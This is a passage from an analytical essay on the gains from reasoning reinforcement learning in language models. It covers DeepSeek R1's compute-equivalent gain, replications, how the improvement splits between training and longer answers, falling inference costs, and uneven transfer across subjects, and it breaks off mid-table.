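With the first slope, R1's gain is about 3, well below the 6.5 to 12 that the same formula gives for o1. Much of the difference comes from V3's higher baseline, which is 59%, compared with 46% or 54% for GPT-4o. Some of V3's score may itself come from reasoning training.

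That makes the figures in the table too low as a measure of reasoning training. But R1 also had a longer answer limit, and both reasoning models were trained on 22,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry, biology and related subjects, the same format as GPQA Diamond, which inflates the figures. A compute-equivalent gain of between 3 and 15 on this test would be unsurprising. Reasoning RL took only a few per cent of V3's pretraining time, so even a gain of 3 would be worthwhile.

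### The same recipe on a smaller model

DeepSeek also applied its method to Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, training it for more than 10,000 steps with the same batch settings as R1-Zero. Separately, it fine-tuned the same base model on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, without reinforcement learning. Training a smaller model on a stronger model's output is called distillation.

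| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B after distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 |

The distilled model scored higher on all four tests, by 26 points on AIME. The smaller model could therefore reason much better than it had learned to through its own trial and error. DeepSeek concludes that small models may need enormous amounts of reinforcement learning and still not match distilled ones, but that surpassing the best existing models will take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

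R1-Zero finished 31 points higher on AIME than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did after reinforcement learning, which is surprising because their base models had similar pretraining compute. A step of reinforcement learning also takes roughly as much arithmetic per token on either model, since V3, the base model for R1-Zero, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek reports that the Qwen2.5 training corpus had 18 trillion tokens. If Alibaba used all of it for the 32-billion-parameter model, pretraining took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴.

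Some of that gap may come from R1-Zero's higher length limit, but even its earlier score of 71.0% is 24 points above the Qwen model's final score. DeepSeek gives no starting score for the Qwen model, so only the final scores can be compared. The results depended heavily on what pretraining had produced, which the pretraining FLOP count doesn't capture. A CEG measured on one base model may therefore be wrong for another that took as much compute to pretrain.

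One reason stronger base models benefit more, according to Epoch AI, is that they find correct answers often enough to learn from them. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, only 7% of its groups of 16 answers contain no correct one, and the model learns nothing from them. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, that share rises to 85%, and most of the compute used on the problem is wasted.

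DeepSeek's early failures fit this explanation. It first tried a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Substantial gains appeared only with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters.

Small models can still gain from reinforcement learning, though. DeepSeek later trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, for about 10,000 steps. It scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. Alibaba had released Qwen2-Math-7B in August 2024, before o1 was released, so the model could not have learned long reasoning from the output of reasoning models.

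### Replications

DeepSeek released R1's weights but not the full details of its training. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the attempts to reproduce R1 and found that several had reached comparable performance using similar methods and public data. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) lists Open-R1, Hugging Face's attempt to rebuild the whole pipeline, and TinyZero, a low-cost version from UC Berkeley. It also cites a 7-billion-parameter model that reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, close to the score of DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter run.

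The closest independent check is Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained from the same Qwen2.5-32B base that DeepSeek used, but with PPO instead of GRPO. *Inherited, Not Invented* reports that it scored 91.4% on MATH-500 in October 2026 tests, while DeepSeek reported 91.6% for its own run. The scores are nearly the same despite the different algorithms, although MATH-500 leaves little room for them to differ.

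Many of the early replications used Qwen2.5, so they are weaker evidence about base models in general. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, point out that Qwen2.5 models already follow instructions and reflect on their own work before any reinforcement learning. They ran the method on ten base models, including Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek-Math and Qwen2.5 models, and found that the models developed in distinctly different ways during training.

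By July 2026 the method had also worked on a larger model than V3. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes applying reinforcement learning to two base models from the Ling-2.5 family under identical settings. The trillion-parameter model reached 89.1% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, and the 104-billion-parameter model reached 71.7% after 5,200 steps. On AIME 2025 they scored 83.3% and 63.5%, respectively. The larger model improved faster throughout training.

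The Ring-Zero result confirms that a stronger base model gains more from the same reinforcement learning. The Ring-Zero team goes too far in concluding that a massive number of parameters is a "fundamental prerequisite" for this kind of training, since its smaller model did about as well as the first published version of R1-Zero, and much smaller models have improved too. None of these runs started from V3-Base, so they confirm that DeepSeek's method works but not the size of the gain it reported for R1-Zero.

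## How much of the gain comes from thinking longer

Reasoning RL changes the model's weights, which the developer pays for once, but it also makes the model write far more, which takes extra compute on every answer. The gains given so far for o1, o3 and R1 include both effects. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, a 2025 Microsoft Research study by Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, found that GPT-4o wrote an average of about 370 tokens per question on GPQA Diamond, while o1 wrote about 3,500.

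The hypothetical larger model in a CEG comparison would also need more compute per answer, but the increase would be smaller than for a reasoning model. If pretraining compute grows tenfold, and model size and training text grow by the same factor, the model is about 3.2 times larger and uses about 3.2 times the compute per token. A reasoning model that writes 30 times as many tokens needs at least 30 times the compute per answer.

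Suppose a laboratory uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain a model with 100 billion active parameters, and the model's answers average 400 tokens. Suppose reasoning RL then gives a CEG of 10 and makes the answers 30 times longer. Pretraining a larger model to get the same gain would have taken another 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but each of its answers would take about 2.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP less than the reasoning model's. The longer answers would therefore use up the saving in training compute after about 170 billion answers, or in less than six months at a billion answers a day.

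### Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off

Users can switch off extended thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which makes it possible to separate, at least in part, the effects of training and thinking. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) says that both settings run the same model. Ho and Berg of Epoch AI divided the gains with thinking by the gain without it to isolate the part due to thinking, and found a roughly even split between training and thinking. The two factors multiply and the split is even on a log scale, so a total gain near 10 means roughly a threefold gain from each.

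The token counts complicate this result. In Epoch AI's runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with thinking off. Turning thinking on multiplied the count by another 10 to 20.

*Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, October 2025) used the same runs to argue for a much more lopsided split. Ord plotted scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens. On MATH Level 5, the four settings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of points. Anthropic reports the same logarithmic pattern for this model on AIME 2024. Ord extended the line back to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's token count and measured how far that model's score fell below it. He calls this gap the "RL boost", the improvement at an equal number of tokens. The rest of the gain comes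 from longer answers.

| Test | Gain at equal tokens (points) | Gain from more tokens (points) | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH Level 5, the gain from using more tokens required answers about 30 times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. On GPQA Diamond, it required more than 10 times the compute per answer.

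These lines are based on very few points, and Ord had to extend them to answer lengths below any of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's averages. A straight line also cannot hold near 0% or 100%, which matters for Mock AIME because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored near 0% on it. Ord tried sigmoids there and found that the RL boost still accounted for much less of the gain than thinking longer did. The RL boost also includes any other improvements Anthropic made between the two models, so the true effect of reinforcement learning at equal length may be even smaller.

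### Where the two readings part

Ho and Berg compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor with extended thinking off in both models, while Ord compares them at an equal number of tokens. Even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as much as its predecessor because it reasons at greater length in its ordinary answers. Ho and Berg attribute the benefit of that extra length to training, while Ord attributes it to inference.

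We can roughly estimate how much this matters from Ord's lines. The full increase in tokens is between 20-fold and 60-fold. On a log scale, the initial doubling or tripling is 19% to 32% of that increase, so it accounts for the same share of the points gained along the line. In the last column below, those points are counted as gains from training instead of inference, assuming that Epoch AI's average token counts apply to each test.

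| Test | Training's share, equal tokens | Training's share, equal setting |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 18% | 33–44% |
| GPQA Diamond | 38% | 49–58% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 8% | 25–38% |

On GPQA Diamond, that change makes Ord's split match Ho and Berg's. In mathematics it closes only part of the gap, and the difference in units probably explains much of the rest. Ord counts percentage points, whereas a CEG depends on log-odds, which give more weight to improvements near zero. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8% on Mock AIME, a rise of 15 points to 23% would be 31% of the total rise in points but 45% of the rise in log-odds.

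Ord's control better isolates the effect of training, because a model that writes three times as much uses more inference compute, whatever the setting is called. Balachandran and colleagues measured 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond. Ord's figures take that to 66% with training at equal length, and then to 81% with longer answers. With the slope of 1.2 used earlier for o1, these steps are equivalent to compute gains of about 2.1 and 4.5, for a total of 9.4. If o1's gain of 10 to 30 on this test divides in the same proportions, only a factor of two or three would remain at equal length. That is a guess, since OpenAI's models may use their tokens differently. In Microsoft's tests, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored about 77%, but Claude averaged about 18,400 tokens per question, five times as many as o1.

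### Why the gain has no unique split

Ord and Epoch AI agree that reinforcement learning teaches the model to make productive use of much longer chains of thought. Without this training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have written 30 times as much and gained little from it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord's later work on the subject, adds that the training also lets the model do tasks that the earlier model could not have done with any amount of inference compute.

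The benefit of each ingredient therefore depends on whether the other is present. These are the GPQA Diamond scores from the example above, in per cent:

| | Short answers | Long thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning RL | 57 | unknown |
| After reasoning RL | 66 | 81 |

Suppose the unknown score is 60%. Adding the training first and then the thinking credits 9 points to training and 15 to thinking. Adding the thinking first credits 3 points to thinking and 21 to training. Both accounts use the same four scores, and neither order is more correct than the other. Averaging them gives 15 points to training and 9 to thinking, exactly the reverse of Ord's split. The order would stop mattering only if the unknown score were 72%, which would mean that long thinking helped the untrained model just as much as the trained one. (In log-odds the required score would be slightly different.)

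Ho and Berg add training first and longer thinking second, as does Ord, so they credit the whole joint effect of the two to thinking. "Mostly from inference-scaling" fairly describes where the running costs come from, but it doesn't mean that users could have had most of the improvement by paying for longer answers from the old model.

### Giving ordinary models more attempts

Researchers can estimate the missing entry in a table like this by giving an ordinary model more inference compute. The model won't make good use of one very long chain of thought, so they usually let it attempt each problem many times.

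Balachandran and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to 256 independent attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes a checker that always recognises a correct answer. On an easy set of travelling-salesman problems, which ask for the shortest route through a group of points, GPT-4o's score rose from 42% to 95%, nearly matching o1's. On a harder set with more points, its score barely changed. Up to 32 attempts in sequence, with feedback after each failure, also helped on the easy set but helped less on AIME 2025.

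The study also gives scores for five attempts per problem:

| Test and model | Average of single attempts | Best of five |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, GPT-4o | 7.3% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025, o1 | 73.3% | 96.7% |
| GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o | 48.1% | 74.2% |
| GPQA Diamond, o1 | 76.7% | 90.4% |

On AIME, taking the best of five attempts raises GPT-4o's score by 6 points and o1's by 23, but GPT-4o is still 60 points behind a single attempt by o1. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o's best of five almost matches a single attempt by o1. Balachandran and colleagues take this as a sign that an ordinary model is highly likely to produce a line of reasoning as accurate as the best reasoning model's. The scores don't support that, because random guessing would do slightly better than GPT-4o. Each question has four options, so five random guesses with a perfect verifier would score 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, compared with GPT-4o's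 74.2%. The AIME comparison is much more informative, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and guessing hardly helps.

A perfect verifier is rarely available. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested methods that don't need one and found that a simple majority vote generally worked at least as well as more elaborate methods. They compared the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B with a version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. Even with 256 samples per question, the instruction-tuned model was less accurate than the reasoning model, which needed far less compute. The researchers acknowledge that a trained verifier might narrow the gap.

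*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares four reasoning and four non-reasoning models. With a vote over eight answers, the non-reasoning models scored 88–92%, below the 95–96% that the reasoning models scored with one answer. Voting removed about 25% of the remaining errors in both groups, but it added 3.5 points to the non-reasoning models and only 1.1 to the reasoning models, which had much less room to improve. The comparison therefore depends on the unit, as Ord's and Ho and Berg's splits do.

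### A trained model that skips its thinking

The other approach is to take thinking away from a model that has already learned to reason. Wang and colleagues cut reasoning models' thinking short and made them answer immediately. As they cut more, accuracy fell to the level of ordinary models.

Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, got a very different result with a gentler method. They took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output and pre-filled its thinking section with a statement that it had finished thinking. The model then went straight to a worked solution, using 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens than with full thinking. On AIME and LiveCodeBench, it still did much better than the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen of the same size. On two tests of formal theorem proving, it did about as well as it did with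 full thinking.

The results are compatible because a model that has to answer immediately cannot reason in writing, while Ma and colleagues' model still wrote out its solution step by step. Some of what that model had learned evidently carried over to ordinary worked solutions, which may also be why Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved with extended thinking off.

The model did better without thinking when tokens were scarce. With a limit of about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, a school mathematics competition, it scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with it, since a long chain of thought that hits the limit rarely reaches an answer. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking gave the better result for a single attempt. The measured value of the training therefore also depends on the token limit used in the comparison, and a limit of 700 can make a model that has to think first look worse than it is.

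### Comparisons at equal inference compute

In *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) ran 19 open models and compared them by estimated FLOP per question instead of tokens. Token counts understate the compute used for long answers, because the attention mechanism compares each new token with all the earlier ones. In their estimates for three typical models, attention takes about 12% of the FLOP at 4,000 tokens and more than half at 32,000.

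Their scores show how unevenly longer thinking helps. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b has three effort settings, and Alibaba offers Qwen3-30B in separate instruction-tuned and thinking versions:

| Model and setting | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 43.3% | 55.0% | 89.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 56.6% | 68.6% | 95.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 80.0% | 70.7% | 95.4% |
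| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 53.3% | 63.1% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 83.3% | 71.7% | 96.0% |

For gpt-oss-20b, only the effort changes, so the 37-point rise on AIME comes entirely from inference. On MATH-500, the benefit stops at medium effort. The Qwen versions differ in training as well as in length. Each AIME score comes from one attempt at 30 problems, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points. Nearly all the models used more compute on questions they got wrong than on those they got right.

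A fair comparison at equal inference compute should also include larger models that don't reason at length. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) tested this with distillation. They had one teacher model answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off, then trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on one set of answers or the other. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning answers scored 55.4% on open-ended mathematics, compared with 53.6% for a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the ordinary answers.

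The reasoning models' outputs were 7 to 15 times longer than those of ordinary models of the same size. At equal FLOP, the ordinary models usually had the best accuracy or close to it. The reasoning models matched them only on open-ended tasks, and only at 7 billion parameters or more. This supports Ord's emphasis on the compute needed to run a model, although the models were small and learned by imitation, without any reinforcement learning of their own. The gap in training efficiency also narrowed as the models grew.

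Newer models may depend more on large token budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that larger budgets substantially raised scores in cybersecurity, on FrontierMath's very hard problems and on two other benchmarks. It also found that fixed-budget tests increasingly understate what newer models can do, and it recommends comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range. A single split measured on Claude 3.7 Sonnet is therefore unlikely to hold for late-2026 models.

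### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Ord argues that longer answers impose a lasting cost because developers cannot spread it over more users, as they can with the cost of training. Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini at its high setting needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at its low setting reached the same score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, a rate of about fivefold per year.

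Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of performance generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found the same range for frontier models, using prices for tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. At that rate, a 30-fold increase in the cost of an answer is offset in about one and a half to two years.

Cheaper hardware explains only part of the fall. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which accounts for a sixth to a quarter of the fall on a log scale. Developers have also trained smaller models to imitate larger ones, made models reason more concisely (as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4) and run them more efficiently. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents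 had grown 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute did about 1.8 times as much work.

Epoch AI warns that the trend may look faster than it is, since small distilled models do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the price per token for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but this is weaker evidence because it doesn't account for how many tokens a reasoning model generates.

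The reply is a good answer to the claim that the cost is lasting, at least for abilities that already exist. It does not dispute Ord's account of where the gain came from. Epoch AI even agrees that, for tasks a model can already solve with more inference, paying for that inference often takes less compute than further reinforcement learning. (It does doubt his estimate of how poor the returns to reinforcement learning are.)

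People who want the newest abilities still have to pay the high price at release. Better chips and serving methods make both long and short answers cheaper, so only shorter reasoning chains reduce the 30-fold ratio between them. The fall from 43 million tokens to 5 million is large, but GPT-5.2 differs from o4-mini in much more than its reasoning training, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the saving came from reinforcement learning.

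## Why gains are larger in mathematics and coding than elsewhere

The gains estimated so far for o1, Claude and R1 come mostly from tests of mathematics and science, where reasoning models do especially well. To see how far the improvement extends, Epoch AI compared the average scores of reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on every benchmark in its collection that had scores for both, including some unpublished results. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, while scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 points.

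Five points is a low bar, because at the slope of 1.2 used earlier for o1, a rise from 50% to 55% corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of only about 1.5. The contrast between individual tests is much sharper. On OTIS Mock AIME, reasoning models are far above the slow upward trend of non-reasoning models. They barely stand out on GeoBench, where a model guesses the latitude and longitude of a photograph, or on Lech Mazur's Writing benchmark, where it has to write coherent and engaging fiction.

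### Open-ended questions judged by people

The choice of benchmarks could explain part of this pattern. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks mostly consist of closed questions with easily checked answers, which are the tasks that suit reasoning models best. The share of real tasks that don't benefit is therefore probably higher than 10%.

The gap between mathematics and writing also appears when people judge open-ended answers. Before releasing o1-preview, OpenAI asked human trainers to choose between anonymised answers from that model and GPT-4o to difficult open-ended prompts. The trainers preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not in some natural-language tasks. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports that they preferred GPT-4o for personal writing. The format was the same throughout and no program marked the answers, so the subject of the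 prompt must account for much of the difference.

o1-preview did better in other early rankings. The Decoder's *Chatbot Arena* reported that it came first in every category on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, although on just under 3,000 votes. Scale AI also ranked it first for following precise instructions, on 1,054 prompts that included brainstorming and text generation, and first for Spanish, ahead of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. These rankings compare finished products, so o1-preview's lead may partly reflect other changes that OpenAI made after GPT-4o. Still, they suggest that its weakness in personal writing was narrow.

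### One model, many gains

The CEG is 1 on a test where reasoning training makes no difference, and below 1 where the reasoning model does worse, because a smaller pretraining run could have reached the lower score. For example, DeepSeek's R1 scored slightly below V3 at following format instructions.

A single compute-equivalent gain for "reasoning" depends on which tests are averaged. Suppose a model has a gain of 100 in competition mathematics and 1 in fiction. The geometric mean is 10, which is too low for mathematics and too high for fiction by a factor of ten. Adding a second mathematics test with a gain of 100 would raise the mean to about 22 without any change in the model.

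The gain can vary just as much within one benchmark. OpenAI's results for GPQA Diamond by subject are below, with the gain calculated at a slope of 1.2:

| Subject | GPT-4o | o1 | Change in points | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | +33.3 | 65 |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | +24.5 | 7 |
| Biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | +7.6 | 2 |

The true slope may differ between subjects, and the biology figure is very uncertain. The subject and overall scores imply that only about 19 of the 198 questions are in biology, so the 7.6 points amount to between one and two questions. The difference between physics and chemistry is based on far more questions. The ninefold gain that Epoch AI reports for o1 on this test is an average over subjects that seem to have benefited very unequally.

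### Calculation, recall and vision

All GPQA questions are multiple choice, so they are equally easy to mark. The gains most likely differ between subjects because some subjects rely more on steps that a model can write down and check. A physics problem often requires a long derivation from a few known laws. Biology questions may depend more on knowing the relevant fact, as SimpleQA questions do, and o1 and R1 also gained little on SimpleQA.

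Recall and reasoning are hard to separate in practice. o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 MMLU subjects, many of which depend heavily on knowledge. Some of those gains were probably small, since the overall score rose by less than three points.

GeoBench also involves images, and Epoch AI suggests that limited visual ability may hold reasoning models back there. The evidence is mixed, because reasoning models do notably better than other models on VPCT, another visual test. o1 also improved on GPT-4o by 9 points on MMMU and 10 on MathVista, both of which include images. Vision probably limits reasoning models only where the hard part is recognising what is in the picture, because written reasoning can help with a diagram once the model has read it correctly.

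Creative work also has a counterexample. On AidanBench, which tests how well models generate creative, open-ended answers, o1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored above GPT-4.5, which is known for good writing. Epoch AI thinks that visual ability and ease of checking probably explain part of the variation in gains, but that nobody can reliably predict how much reasoning will help on a particular benchmark.

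### Does practice in mathematics carry over?

Another possible explanation is that developers simply train on more mathematics and code. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, examined 18 open models whose makers had disclosed the data they used for reinforcement learning. Fourteen of the 18 had trained only on mathematics, code or both. Two had trained on finance, one on instruction following and one on conversation. (The search looked for models described in terms of reasoning, which would favour mathematics and code.)

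Before reasoning models existed, developers had also used reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve conversation and writing. If GPT-4o had that training, the baseline for o1 already includes the benefit, and there was less left to gain in those areas.

If extra practice explains the gap, training on mathematics alone should help much less in other fields. Hu and colleagues compared each of the 18 models with its starting model on 16 benchmarks. Scores rose by an average of 2.87 points on tasks from the same field as the training data and fell by an average of 3.19 points on the rest. Results varied widely between models. DeepScaleR, a small mathematics model, gained 5.1 points in mathematics and 1.7 elsewhere, while a 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30 points in coding and lost 23 in other fields.

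These models differ in much more than their data, so Hu and colleagues also trained three versions of one model with identical settings, each on 40,000 problems of a different kind: mathematics, code, or knowledge-based reasoning from other subjects. Training on mathematics improved performance on code, and vice versa, but neither improved performance in law, finance or medicine. Training on the knowledge-based problems improved performance on both mathematics and code.

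The starting model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and DeepSeek had already fine-tuned it on R1's output, so it could reason at length before the experiment began. This may be why the gains from further training are modest.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base, which had only been pretrained, on about 47,000 mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base model on correct solutions to those problems written by a larger Qwen model. Reinforcement learning improved the model's results on all twelve tests, eight of which were not mathematics. Fine-tuning improved mathematics nearly as much but seriously harmed performance elsewhere. On IF-Eval, which tests instruction following, the model fine-tuned on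 long reasoning fell from 69.2% to 42.3%.

Reinforcement learning also changed the model's output much less than fine-tuning did. Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets, then counted the words and symbols that the original model would have ranked differently. They found 14 after reinforcement learning, mostly relevant to the request, and 158 after fine-tuning, including six instances of "Wait". Fine-tuning had evidently carried patterns from long mathematical reasoning into the email.

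Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the experiment in October 2026 with the same base model and almost the same problems, about 48,000 of them. They added a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which is instruction-tuned. Training ran for 200 steps of 512 problems, with 16 answers to each, or about 1.6 million rollouts per model. The table gives scores in per cent before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics:

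| Test | Qwen3-14B, Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
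| HEAD-QA (healthcare) | 37.6 → 40.2 | 36.1 → 37.0 | 39.2 → 38.7 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | – | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 → 74.0 | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| IF-Eval (instruction following) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval (hallucination) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

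Both models in the newer experiment improved in mathematics overall, though Gemma's gains were small and its score fell slightly on one of the four mathematics tests. Outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse on 8 of 14 tests. Qwen got better at planning and science questions and worse at using tools, while Gemma did the reverse. Both got a little worse at resisting attempts to elicit harmful answers.

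Gemma had already been instruction-tuned and Qwen had not, which may explain part of the contrast. Qwen, like V3-Base, could gain just by learning to answer in the expected form. Hu and colleagues deliberately chose mostly models that could already follow basic instructions, which probably also helps explain why they found so little transfer.

The base model's scores depend heavily on the testing method. Before any training, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 10.7% on ACPBench in one study and 54.3% in the other. This 44-point gap is more than three times the 12-point improvement that Cheng and colleagues measured after training. It also distorts the "transferability index" that Huan and colleagues use, which divides the average relative improvement on other tasks by that in mathematics. They report an index of 79.6 for other reasoning tasks, but it would be about 15 without ACPBench.

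Some of the apparent damage from fine-tuning may also come from answer formatting. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, both fine-tuned models scored exactly 0% on HaluEval and on a science test. A model that had only lost knowledge would still get some answers right by chance, so the scoring software probably couldn't parse the answers.

The transfer studies support the view that developers' choice of training data matters. Training on mathematics reliably improves performance in mathematics, usually helps with programming, and has unpredictable effects on everything else. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training raised its score on CodeContests, a programming test, from 23.6% to 30.2%. Its AIME 2024 score also rose, from 33.1% to 46.2%, but its scores for tool use and instruction following fell a little further.

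### A change in which strategies a model picks

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by separating an answer into two stages, choosing a strategy and carrying it out. In their account, reinforcement learning mainly changes the choice of strategy. The model becomes more likely to choose strategies that worked on the training problems, including on new problems that it represents in a similar way. Its performance on a new task improves if those strategies suit the task and worsens if the task needs a strategy that training has made less likely.

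Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that after long training the probability of choosing a strategy that works on a new problem is

P_after = P_before(S and M) / P_before(S)

S is the set of strategies that training has favoured for problems like this one, and M is the set that would work on it. P_before is the probability that the model, before training, would choose a strategy in a given set.

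Suppose that before mathematics training, a model uses algebra 30% of the time, exhaustive search 20% and a remembered fact 50%. Training then makes it use only algebra and search, which together had a probability of 50%, in the same ratio as before. Its chance of choosing a working strategy rises from 30% to 30/50, or 60%, on a new problem that only algebra can solve, but falls from 50% to zero on one that only the remembered fact can solve.

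Real training doesn't go this far, and the measured losses are mostly a few points. But there is direct evidence that training changes the choice of strategy. For each of 240 questions, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers from Qwen before training and 16 after, and had a language model group the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model's 16 answers used three strategies, while all 16 answers after training used the same binary search.

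Training narrowed the choice of strategies, but about 13% of the answers after training used a strategy that was absent from the 16 earlier answers to the same question. These strategies may have been rare before training rather than new.

The 240 questions come from six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, and Qwen's score rose on all six. The counts therefore don't show that lost strategies caused the declines in instruction following or tool use. The theory also can't predict which tasks a model will get worse at, because that depends on which problems the model represents as similar and which strategies each task needs. It explains how the same training data can help one model and harm another, since they start with different preferences.

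### Training without a simple check

The most common explanation for the larger gains in mathematics and coding is that a program can check the answers. Epoch AI has argued that reinforcement learning works best where attempts are easy to check, because the model then gets frequent feedback. A robot arm may need several minutes for one attempt at loading a dishwasher, while a program can check huge numbers of attempted proofs in parallel. In video editing, judging a single choice may require an expert's time. Software engineering falls in between because tests can check a fix but take a long time to run, which is why DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks for R1.

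Epoch AI argues that large gains require both answers that are easy to check and pretraining data with plenty of information relevant to the task. Ease of checking alone can't explain the gains, because reasoning models improved little on GeoBench and SimpleQA, where a program can mark the answers. It marks a GeoBench answer by measuring the distance between two points on a map, and a SimpleQA answer by comparing it with a stored fact.

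Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested how much checkable answers matter. Earlier comparisons had changed the training questions and the type of reward together, so nobody could tell which one mattered. Yin and colleagues varied them separately, training Qwen3-4B-Base in each run on 5,000 prompts from competition mathematics, many academic subjects, ordinary chat requests or a mixture. In some runs, a rule compared the final answer with a reference answer. In others, a reward model (a neural network trained on human preferences) scored the whole response without a reference answer.

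The main results are below, in per cent. HumanEval is a coding test. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers over a reference model's on open-ended requests.

| Training prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–2026 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
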